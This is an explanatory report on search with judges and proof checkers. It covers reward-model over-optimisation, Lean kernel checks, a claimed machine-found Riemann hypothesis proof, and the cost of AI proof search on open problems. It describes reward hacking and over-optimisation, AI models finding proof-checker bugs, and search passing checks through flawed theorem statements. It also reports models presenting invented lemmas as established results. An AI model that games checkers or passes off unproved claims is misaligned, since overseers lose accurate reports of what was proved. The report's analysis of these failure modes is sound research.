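Published accuracy figures for judges of stories often violate the last assumption. Telling a prize-winning story from a clumsy one is easier than ranking two drafts from the same model, so a judge tested on pairs of very unequal quality will seem more accurate than it would be in a search. If the human readers in the test are inconsistent, the measured accuracy may instead be too low.

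### Random noise and systematic bias

In this model, the errors are random noise, which reduces the gain to a fixed fraction *ρ* of what a perfect judge would achieve. A search through stories would then keep improving for as long as a search with a perfect judge does, so this kind of noise cannot by itself make the search stall.

Averaging several readings of each draft reduces noise, since independent errors tend to cancel. If a judge with 60% accuracy reads each draft ten times independently, the average score has a correlation of 0.72 with quality, which is about as good as a single reading by a judge with 75% accuracy. With 1,000 readings in total, a search that gives ten to each of 100 drafts gains 1.80 standard deviations, compared with only 1.00 for one reading of each of 1,000 drafts.

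The conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a judge gives one draft in a thousand a perfect mark by accident. This hardly matters with ten drafts. Among 10,000, about ten will get such a mark, and the search will return one of them, which is no better than picking a draft at random. Rare large errors can therefore undo the gain even if they are random. Having the judge read each draft several times would help here too, because the same draft is unlikely to get an accidental perfect mark twice.

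A systematic bias is an error that recurs whenever a draft has a certain feature, as when a judge gives extra credit for length. If length is unrelated to quality, the bias slows the search as noise does, but repeated readings don't remove it. The outcome is worse if longer drafts are better up to a point and then become tedious. The longest of ten drafts may be a fuller story that the judge is right to prefer, but the longest of 10,000 may ramble. The judge will still prefer it, so the selected story then gets worse as the search grows.

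### Over-optimisation

Researchers use the term over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard measurements, made at OpenAI. The team used a judge model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much for so many texts. They treated this model's scores, which they called the gold reward, as the true measure of quality. The model compared 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary requests, and the team used most of these comparisons to train smaller judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then generated many responses, kept the one that a small judge scored highest, and checked its gold reward.

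They measured the strength of the selection by how far it moved the output away from what the model normally writes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they separate. For best-of-many search with *N* samples, it is

KL = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from the winner's rank. If *u* is the share of the model's ordinary output that scores lower than a given text, then *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a random sample, while for the winner of *N* it has density *Nu*ᴺ⁻¹. Comparing the two gives the formula, provided that ties are rare. The divergence is 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

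With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the small judge. The reward rises at first, peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then falls. Take the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2. The gain is 0.90 with 10 samples, 1.18 with 100 and 1.25 with 1,000, which is close to the peak. With 60,000 samples it is back to 1.16, slightly less than with 100. The decline is slow because *d* grows so slowly with *N*. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from searches with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

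The term *αd* corresponds to the gain formula for a noisy judge, since both *d* and E[max of *N*] grow roughly as the square root of log *N*. The term −*βd*² is the additional loss. Gao and colleagues pointed out that normally distributed noise cannot produce a decline, and attributed the decline mainly to samples unlike those the small judge had trained on. On such samples, a rule that worked in training, such as preferring longer answers, may fail. Larger judges had a smaller *β*, so their peaks were higher. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

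A similar rise and fall appears when developers use preferences to train the model itself. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues described it with the curve *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate judge. In its experiments, correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

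Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, smaller judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and searches through up to 8,192 responses. The highest gain a judge could deliver grew roughly as the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of training comparisons. A curve based on log *M* fitted almost as well, but the data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root.

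Aouad and colleagues derived the rule from a model much like the one above, in which the search uses noisy comparisons to pick among responses whose quality is normally distributed. The gain is at most *σ* times the square root of 2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2*qM*)), where *q* is the share of the compared responses that are relevant to a request. The limit depends on the amount of search or the amount of data, whichever is smaller. Since KL is close to log *N*, searching through ten times as many drafts is worthwhile only with about ten times as many human comparisons.

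In both experiments a model stood in for the human reader, so neither measured how far a small judge's choices drift from what people like. Gao and colleagues noted that people who label texts may choose ones that only appear to be what they want, a further source of error that their set-up leaves out. Anyone who uses a judge model to search for stories also has no gold reward to show where quality peaks. The judge's own scores keep rising after quality has begun to fall, so the only way to notice the decline is to have people read some of the top-scoring stories.

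## What a machine check of a proof establishes

Premise 3 holds that formal proofs have a check that is cheap, automatic and almost never wrong. A very small example shows how the check works. Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names the theorem `swap` and states it. The letters *p* and *q* stand for any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and *h* is an assumed proof that *p* and *q* are both true. The claim, `q ∧ p`, comes just before `:=`, and the proof comes after it. `h.left` is the part of *h* that proves *p*, and `h.right` is the part that proves *q*. `And.intro` is a rule of logic that combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of the first "and" the second.

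Lean passes the proof to its kernel, the small part of the program that applies the rules of logic. The kernel determines what each piece proves. Here the rule takes a proof of *q* and then a proof of *p* and produces a proof of `q ∧ p`, which matches the claim, so the kernel accepts it. If the author had written `And.intro h.left h.right`, the rule would have produced a proof of `p ∧ q`. A human reader might let that pass, since the order of two true statements makes no difference, but that is what the theorem was supposed to prove, so the kernel rejects it.

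Mathematicians rarely spell out longer proofs in this much detail. They use tactics, which are commands that make a program work out routine steps. Lean's website shows a seven-line proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and most of the reasoning in it is left to a tactic called `grind`. A bug in `grind` may waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still checks the steps that the tactic produces. Authors can also cite Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

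*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) proves that 2 = 2 by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal. People use it to mark steps they mean to fill in later. Lean tracks which theorems depend on a `sorry` or an added assumption, so a proper check includes looking at that record. Most modern mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms. One treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other, another allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection without giving a rule, and the third allows equivalent objects to count as the same.

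An accepted proof therefore means that the formal statement follows from those axioms and from the definitions it uses.

### Why checking is cheap

A proof in a journal leaves out most of its steps, and a reader has to reconstruct them. A formal proof includes every step, so the kernel only has to apply each named rule to the named inputs and compare the output with the expected result.

Checking a formal proof is easy because whoever wrote it has already done the hard work. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and is about 500,000 lines long. Models now do much of this writing. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had produced in 11 days.

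The AI researcher John Wentworth argued that checking is not easier than making in general, though many people believe it is. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Another example, from the discussion of Wentworth's argument, is multiplying two large prime numbers. The multiplication is quick, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which is practically impossible for large enough numbers.

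In both examples, the maker could have supplied information that would make checking easier. If the number comes with its two factors, the checker needs only one multiplication and two quick tests. If the program comes with a proof that it stops, the checker needs only to follow the proof, and can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Lean works on this principle. No method can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but checking whether a given text proves a statement is routine. Nobody knows what a writer could attach to a story that would let a program confirm that the story is good.

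Another reply was that the hard cases are borderline ones. If a pile of sand is 6.0000001 inches tall, it takes precise instruments to confirm that it is over six inches, but one can ask for a taller pile. Wentworth answered that this breaks down when something is trying to get bad outputs past the checker, because the checker then has to be right about every possible input. The two sides also disagreed about computer security. It is usually easy to confirm a flaw in a program once someone has pointed it out, and much harder to confirm that there are no flaws. Wentworth added that people who rarely notice a successful deception can't conclude that deceptions are rare.

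I think this sinks the general slogan and leaves Premise 3 intact for the proof itself.

 The statement of the theorem is a different matter, because nothing comes with it to certify that it says what its author meant.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short burst of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding mistakes in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Unlike a random false acceptance, such a bug works every time for anyone who has found it, and a wide search is one way to find it. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being told to.

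The usual protection is to export the finished proof and run it through other kernels written by different people, often in different programming languages. This is like asking several language models to judge a piece of writing, but it works better because separately written programs are less likely to share a bug than language models are to share a mistake. An error in Lean's logic would still affect all the kernels. Breitner addressed this with a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

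### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close to its expected value as possible. Thousands of published results depend on the hypothesis.

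On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. It also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. The proof was written in Lean code and came with a four-page note but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, drafted with Claude, but chose not to publish it. At 400 words a page, one person reading at the speed for fiction would need about three working years to finish it, and mathematics takes longer to read.

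Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), listing four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. They are a useful guide to what happened next.

For this theorem, experts could settle whether the formal statement matches the informal one before any proof existed. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which the journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described. It says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The definition excludes the negative even numbers because they are the well-understood zeros, and 1 because the function has no finite value there.

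*Does the code compile?* To compile the code, Lean goes through every file, runs the tactics and builds the full proofs. The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files without an error by the afternoon of the release. Compiling was the slow part. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, put it at 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

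A proof can pass a machine check without proving the intended statement. For example, a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` could rest on a doctored definition of the zeta function. To check for this, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems with `sorry` in place of each proof. Two independent tools, Comparator and a mode of con-leche, compared these statements with the ones proved in Alpöge's code, and they matched.

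Lean's kernel rechecked every file to test whether the proof was valid or exploited a bug, and it rejected none. On Sutherland's machine, a kernel called nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the full exported proof in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche checked its 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in three and a quarter minutes. Both runs used dozens of processor threads. In another checker, lean4lean, five files required calculations longer than the default allowed, and they passed once Sutherland raised the limit. A short line in a proof can require a long computation, so checking is not necessarily quick.

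On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through the same four points and declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. According to Maier, some runs were still unfinished the next morning, including the kernel stage of the official Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for.

That run soon mattered less, because on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof. It came in two editions, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000, and its theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who had finished four checks of the original on 21 November, ran the compact edition through the full Comparator procedure. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann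 Hypothesis* that all six kernels had accepted it after five hours. Sutherland's runs gave the same result.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that describes months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance. This was not best-of-many search, so the episode is evidence about the checker. Within about a day, people who could not have read the proof had good grounds for believing it, and running the kernels took no more help from them than it would for a two-line theorem. A proof attempt of the traditional kind, a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, appeared the same day. Its readers had to look for gaps themselves, and within hours some of them, using AI models, reported problems.

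### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives an example of a false statement that looks like a known theorem. Two lines of Lean state that, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to the cube of another, and likewise for higher powers. But Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile. No one could prove this statement, but a mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem assumes that some number is both above 3 and below 2, any conclusion follows, and the kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof.

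A two-line statement is easy to read, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. At the time of Buzzard's post, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is evidence because a wrong entry in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence than reading the definitions would provide.

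Sometimes the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and by Buzzard's count, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code left out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code included it. In one case, the paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the Lean code proves a corollary. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume that the main theorem was checked.

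*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a model working on a Lean problem until an outside tool accepts the result or the money runs out. For some problems, the tool also accepts a disproof. The researchers tried the program on 236 statements from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems written in Lean. It settled eight open problems, but it also produced short "disproofs" of several statements that had been formalized incorrectly. One was the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about which shapes are really spheres, whose formal version was missing a hypothesis. Because the conjecture is so famous, a short disproof immediately suggests that the statement is wrong, but a similar error in an obscure problem might be recorded as a discovery.

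The difficulty with Erdős problem 728 was in the question itself. Paul Erdős and his co-authors asked how large *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*!*b*! divides *n*!*k*!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Taken literally, the question is trivial, because if *a* = *n*, then *k* = *b*, the two products are equal, and *k* can be as large as anyone likes. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains that excluding such answers requires a further condition, for instance that *a* and *b* both stay below a fixed fraction of *n*. Under conditions of that kind, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's proving system Aristotle together showed that *k* can grow in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. The kernel would also have accepted the trivial answer, so people had to decide which question was worth answering.

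Wide search makes people more likely to discover these faults, and also more likely to be fooled by them. Suppose a genuine proof turns up once in a million samples, and a proof that uses a slip in the statement turns up once in a thousand. A search of 1,000 samples will then probably find the slip and almost certainly miss the genuine proof, even if the model isn't trying to exploit the slip. The same happens across a collection of problems. If 20 out of 1,000 open problems have a faulty statement that is easy to settle, and the model can settle all of those and 2% of the others, about half of its 40 "solutions" will be to the wrong problem. Checking the proofs with extra kernels doesn't help, because each kernel will correctly accept all of them.

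Tools such as Comparator and SafeVerify, which Moalla and colleagues used, compare the finished proof with the original statement and reject placeholders and added assumptions, so a model can't pass by changing the statement. They can't check whether the original statement was right. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, therefore tells mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes all their proofs.

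Besides reading a statement, people can test it by letting a model try to disprove it first, as happened by accident with the Poincaré conjecture. They can also derive something familiar from it. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's result with earlier Lean work to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A mistake in the definition of the zeta function would probably have made that derivation fail.

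Wentworth's objection applies here. Anyone can confirm a fault in a statement once somebody has found it, as with the zeros in Fermat's equation, but no procedure confirms that there are none. Premise 3 still holds in practice because people have to examine the statement only once, however many attempts at a proof the search samples, whereas with a story they have to read every draft.

### Correct, and not understood

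Lean accepted both Alpöge's 17-million-line proof and Sernau's 76,000-line version, but the two are hardly equivalent for a mathematician. Jay reports that only 6.6% of the original goes into the final argument, while the rest builds the theory it needs. Jay also reports that volunteers who tried to trim the original automatically could remove only about 8%, so the reduction to 76,000 lines required a rewrite.

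Maier said in November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. People have started working on an explanation. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the proof in 14 components, with one hard estimate about sums over primes and two well-understood steps that lead from that estimate to the hypothesis. Rubinstein's working guide, written with three AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical language but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

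Mathematicians also want a proof they can understand because understanding it can lead to new results. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist, greets the proof with "Amazing!" in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, then repeats advice given to students that the goal is understanding, not being first to press the button. Erdős 728 is a small example of what a readable proof can lead to. After Sothanaphan rewrote the Lean proof as ordinary mathematics, Carl Pomerance, an expert on such questions, extended his own earlier work to reach similar results, and modifications of the argument solved two more of Erdős's problems. The kernel had accepted the system's theorem without indicating that it could be improved, but Terence Tao noticed that the same method gives a much stronger bound.

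The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted with concern in September that researchers had begun using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a way others could follow. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of a large formal library but think that rushing to build one would more likely do lasting damage than good.

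A program can measure a proof's length, but the shortest valid proof is not always the most illuminating. The rewritten Riemann proof has two editions, and the one meant for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one. A search that kept the shortest accepted proof would have picked the wrong edition for anyone who wanted to learn from it. Like an editor with a thousand drafts, someone who wants the most illuminating of a thousand valid proofs has to read them or trust a judge that may be mistaken.

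## What search with a proof checker has achieved and what it costs

The simplest way to search for a formal proof is to have a model write complete proofs until Lean accepts one. Brown and colleagues did this with general-purpose models in 2024, drawing 10,000 samples per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model trained to write whole proofs in Lean, made thousands of attempts per theorem in the same way. This is best-of-many search in the strict sense, because each attempt starts from scratch and Lean only accepts or rejects the finished text.

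AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for a proof step by step instead of sampling whole proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. At each step, Lean lists the facts established so far and the goals still to be proved. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes this list as input, proposes several tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. Lean runs each tactic and returns a new list, and the program concentrates its search on the most promising branches. If a tactic splits a goal into parts, the program has to prove all of them. If the tenth step is bad, the program can keep the nine good steps before it, which would be lost if it were sampling whole proofs.

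AlphaProof learned mostly from proofs that the proof checker Lean had accepted. It first trained on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. It then tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from roughly a million problems written in ordinary language. Even a mistranslated statement was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it. This training took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 search steps each. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more search.

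Searching longer also helped, but slowly. Increasing the search time on one chip from two minutes to twelve hours, a factor of 360, raised the solve rate on Olympiad and university contest problems by a little over ten percentage points. Training on variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, added another 15 points but could take hundreds of chip-days per problem. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, after several days of computing. Together with a separate geometry program, it achieved a silver-medal score.

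Contest problems soon stopped being much of a test. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, and two other systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. By October 2026, Moalla and colleagues had reported that their program h1, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 670 of 672 older Putnam problems at an average cost of $9.17. Researchers turned to problems that nobody had solved.

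### Open problems, with the failures counted

Individual successes on open problems are weak evidence of how often a method works. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Published ratios can mislead too. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open and reported 13 results. That ratio is not a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were solutions found in existing papers and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

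Several studies in 2026 ran a system on a list of problems and reported how many it settled. The largest study tested DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). *OEIS Open* (2026) later gave some of the same problems to general-purpose models.

| Study | Problems | Limit per problem | Settled |
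|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 statements from Erdős problems | 3,000 working sessions | 9 (2.5%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | No dollar limit given | 44 (9%) |
| *OEIS Open*, best model | The same 492 conjectures | $50 | 30% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, best model | 68 conjectures from Erdős problems | $300 and 72 hours | 2 (3%) |
| Moalla and colleagues | 236 open targets from Formal Conjectures | A spending cap | 8 (3.4%) |

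The percentages are not comparable across rows because the problems differ so much in difficulty. The 353 Erdős statements were all those that volunteers had written in Lean by early February 2026, including parts and variants of problems. The nine successes belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count four of these as unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depends on which meaning of "density" Erdős had in mind. The other two remain open because the system settled only some parts or a variant. Two of the statements it settled had been open for 56 years.

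Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, and note that this excludes the cost of finding out which problems the system could solve. If each of the 344 failures cost $300, the same as a typical success, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success. The true figure may well be higher, because successful searches stopped early and failed ones ran to their limit.

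*FrontierMath Erdős* tests AI models on open Erdős conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures from 652 that were still open in August 2026. He had criticised the use of his site to measure AI, because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, though he considers a few results, such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a watershed. For this test he picked problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, without human help or internet access, and had to produce a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation.

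A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs for $218 and proved one about the prime factors of sums for $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none of the conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. That is cheap for a result of this standard, but a mathematician who cares about one particular conjecture on the list would most likely have spent $300 without getting a solution.

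The conjectures about integer sequences, taken from an online encyclopedia, are easier, and their importance is uncertain. DeepMind had its model Gemini pick suitable ones and translate them into Lean. Before trying a conjecture, the system had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms. These conjectures are a good measure of how quickly models improved. In *OEIS Open*, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each settled between 22% and 30% of them, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a subset of 100.

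The eight results from h1 cover variants of two Erdős problems, three conjectures about sequences, the existence of a certain quantum state, and two conjectures about graphs. Moalla and colleagues had to repair the formal statements of both graph conjectures before h1 could prove the intended versions.

### One long attempt or several

An "attempt" in these studies is very different from a sample in the sense of best-of-many search. In h1 it proceeds as follows.

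1. The model receives a file with the theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. It edits the file a little at a time. After each edit, Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and the goals still open. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of proof separately.
3. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, a separate program compares the result with the original statement and checks the proof.
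4. If the proof fails, another model call condenses the session into a summary of what Lean has confirmed, what went wrong and which lemmas looked useful.
5. The model continues from the current file with this summary, and the cycle repeats until a proof passes or the money runs out.

One Putnam proof passed only after 1,123 of these rounds, and a proof in algebra took 95 hours. The results also depend on the instructions. The model is told not to stop just because a problem is open, and the summaries leave out any conclusion that the problem is impossible. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with these detailed instructions solved more problems than six attempts with a one-line instruction did.

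An attempt can continue for as long as someone pays for it, so a fixed budget can fund one long attempt or several shorter ones. Moalla and colleagues compared these options on Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had already solved, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to make 16 attempts at each. On five of the problems, single attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including the cost of failures. Groups of three attempts, all stopped as soon as one succeeded, needed $202 to do at least as well. A long attempt keeps the lemmas it has proved and its record of dead ends, which a new attempt would have to rediscover.

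With more money, repeated attempts did better. When every attempt could run to its full length, groups of three attempts succeeded about 96% of the time, and groups of ten always succeeded. The comparison leaves out a sixth problem, Erdős 125, where all 16 attempts ended because Lean timed out. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus proved it in half of its attempts.

Repeated attempts can also save money when the time needed to find a proof varies a lot. In an example adapted from Moalla and colleagues, an attempt finds a proof for $1 with probability 0.8, finds one for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Two attempts run side by side succeed 99% of the time and cost $9.92 on average, because in 96% of cases at least one finds a proof for $1, and the other is then stopped. The best division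 therefore depends on the problem, and nobody knows in advance which kind they have.

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran repeated attempts on their much harder list, though less systematically and often with larger budgets. The table shows every conjecture that GPT-6 Astra solved at least once.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
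| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably Erdős's oldest open problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the model disproved this.

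Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed. The total bill was more than $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the original test, for three extra solutions. A few conjectures are solved on nearly every attempt, a few are solved sometimes, and most have a chance of success too small to measure with a handful of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in collections of contest problems. Repetition helps mainly with the conjectures that are solved sometimes.

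### What the checker does besides filtering

In whole-proof sampling, a checker tests finished samples and picks out the good ones, as in the argument about proofs and fiction. Lean does much more than this in the newer systems.

Lean can check a lemma separately from the proof that uses it, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a proof needs ten ideas and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each one on a given try. Sampling whole proofs would take about ten billion attempts on average. If Lean can confirm each idea separately, the model needs about ten tries for each, or 100 in all. In general, with *m* steps that each succeed with probability *q*, sampling whole proofs takes 1/*q*ᵐ attempts on average, while proving the steps separately takes *m*/*q* attempts at single steps.

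In AlphaProof Nexus, a model writes a sketch, which is a proof with `sorry` in the unfinished places, and passes the gaps to AlphaProof. The system stores every lemma it proves so later sketches with the same gap can reuse it. Tsoukalas and colleagues show part of a run on Erdős 125, which asks how thickly certain sums are spread among the whole numbers. AlphaProof filled three of the four gaps in a sketch. The model then broke the fourth into three smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all.

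The calculation assumes that somebody already knows the ten steps, and finding them can be the hardest part. When AlphaProof Nexus failed, its best sketches often left a single gap that restated the whole theorem in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this made no difference. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model had made up but described as established results. Lean can check that a lemma is enough to finish the proof, but not whether an unproved lemma is true or easier to prove than the theorem.

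AlphaProof Nexus therefore uses judge models to choose which unfinished sketches to develop, as a search for a good story might. A cheaper version of Gemini compares seven sketches at a time for clarity, plausibility and novelty, and the system turns the results into ratings like those used in chess. The sketches with invented lemmas were among the highest-rated ones from failed searches, so the judges clearly make mistakes. These mistakes only waste effort, because Lean still has to accept the final proof. A search for a story has no later check to catch the judge's mistakes.

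Lean's error messages help too, provided the model can act on them one at a time. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, a similar loop that rewrites the entire proof after each round of feedback. With the same Gemini model and a budget of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. On one problem from 1972, AxProverBase failed after 287 versions, which cost $20. Most of them had trivial faults, such as a reference to a library file that didn't exist. h1 solved the same problem for 15 cents, with 20 small edits and three tests.

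The results of h1 depend on more than its tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, solved 63 of 100 hard algebra problems in its ordinary form and 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools. Using the same model, h1 solved 83, because it also forces the work to continue after a rejection. On one problem, Claude Code submitted the same file 170 times.

Finally, accepted proofs become training data, as they did for AlphaProof. Training raises the chance that the next attempt succeeds, so checking many proofs once can reduce the search needed for every later problem. A checker that only filtered proofs would provide none of these benefits. Fiction has no comparable checker. Besides judging finished stories, one would have to reliably identify which scene fails, approve parts that remain good whatever the writer does with the rest, and mark millions of practice stories correctly.

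### How much of the success is best-of-many search

These systems still use best-of-many search as an outer layer. The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus runs several independent workers on the same theorem and stops when one of them finds a proof. Within each worker, drafts build on earlier ones, so they are not independent samples, and the pass@k formula applies only to whole workers.

The outer layer can still contribute a lot. On the six Erdős problems that Moalla and colleagues used, one worker of the basic AlphaProof Nexus succeeded 36% of the time, three succeeded 63% and ten succeeded 82%. A single h1 attempt succeeded 69% of the time, so repetition had less room to improve the result. Ten attempts reached 83%, the highest rate possible for h1 because it only ever solved five of the six problems. Groups of ten are also far smaller than the thousands of samples used in whole-proof search.

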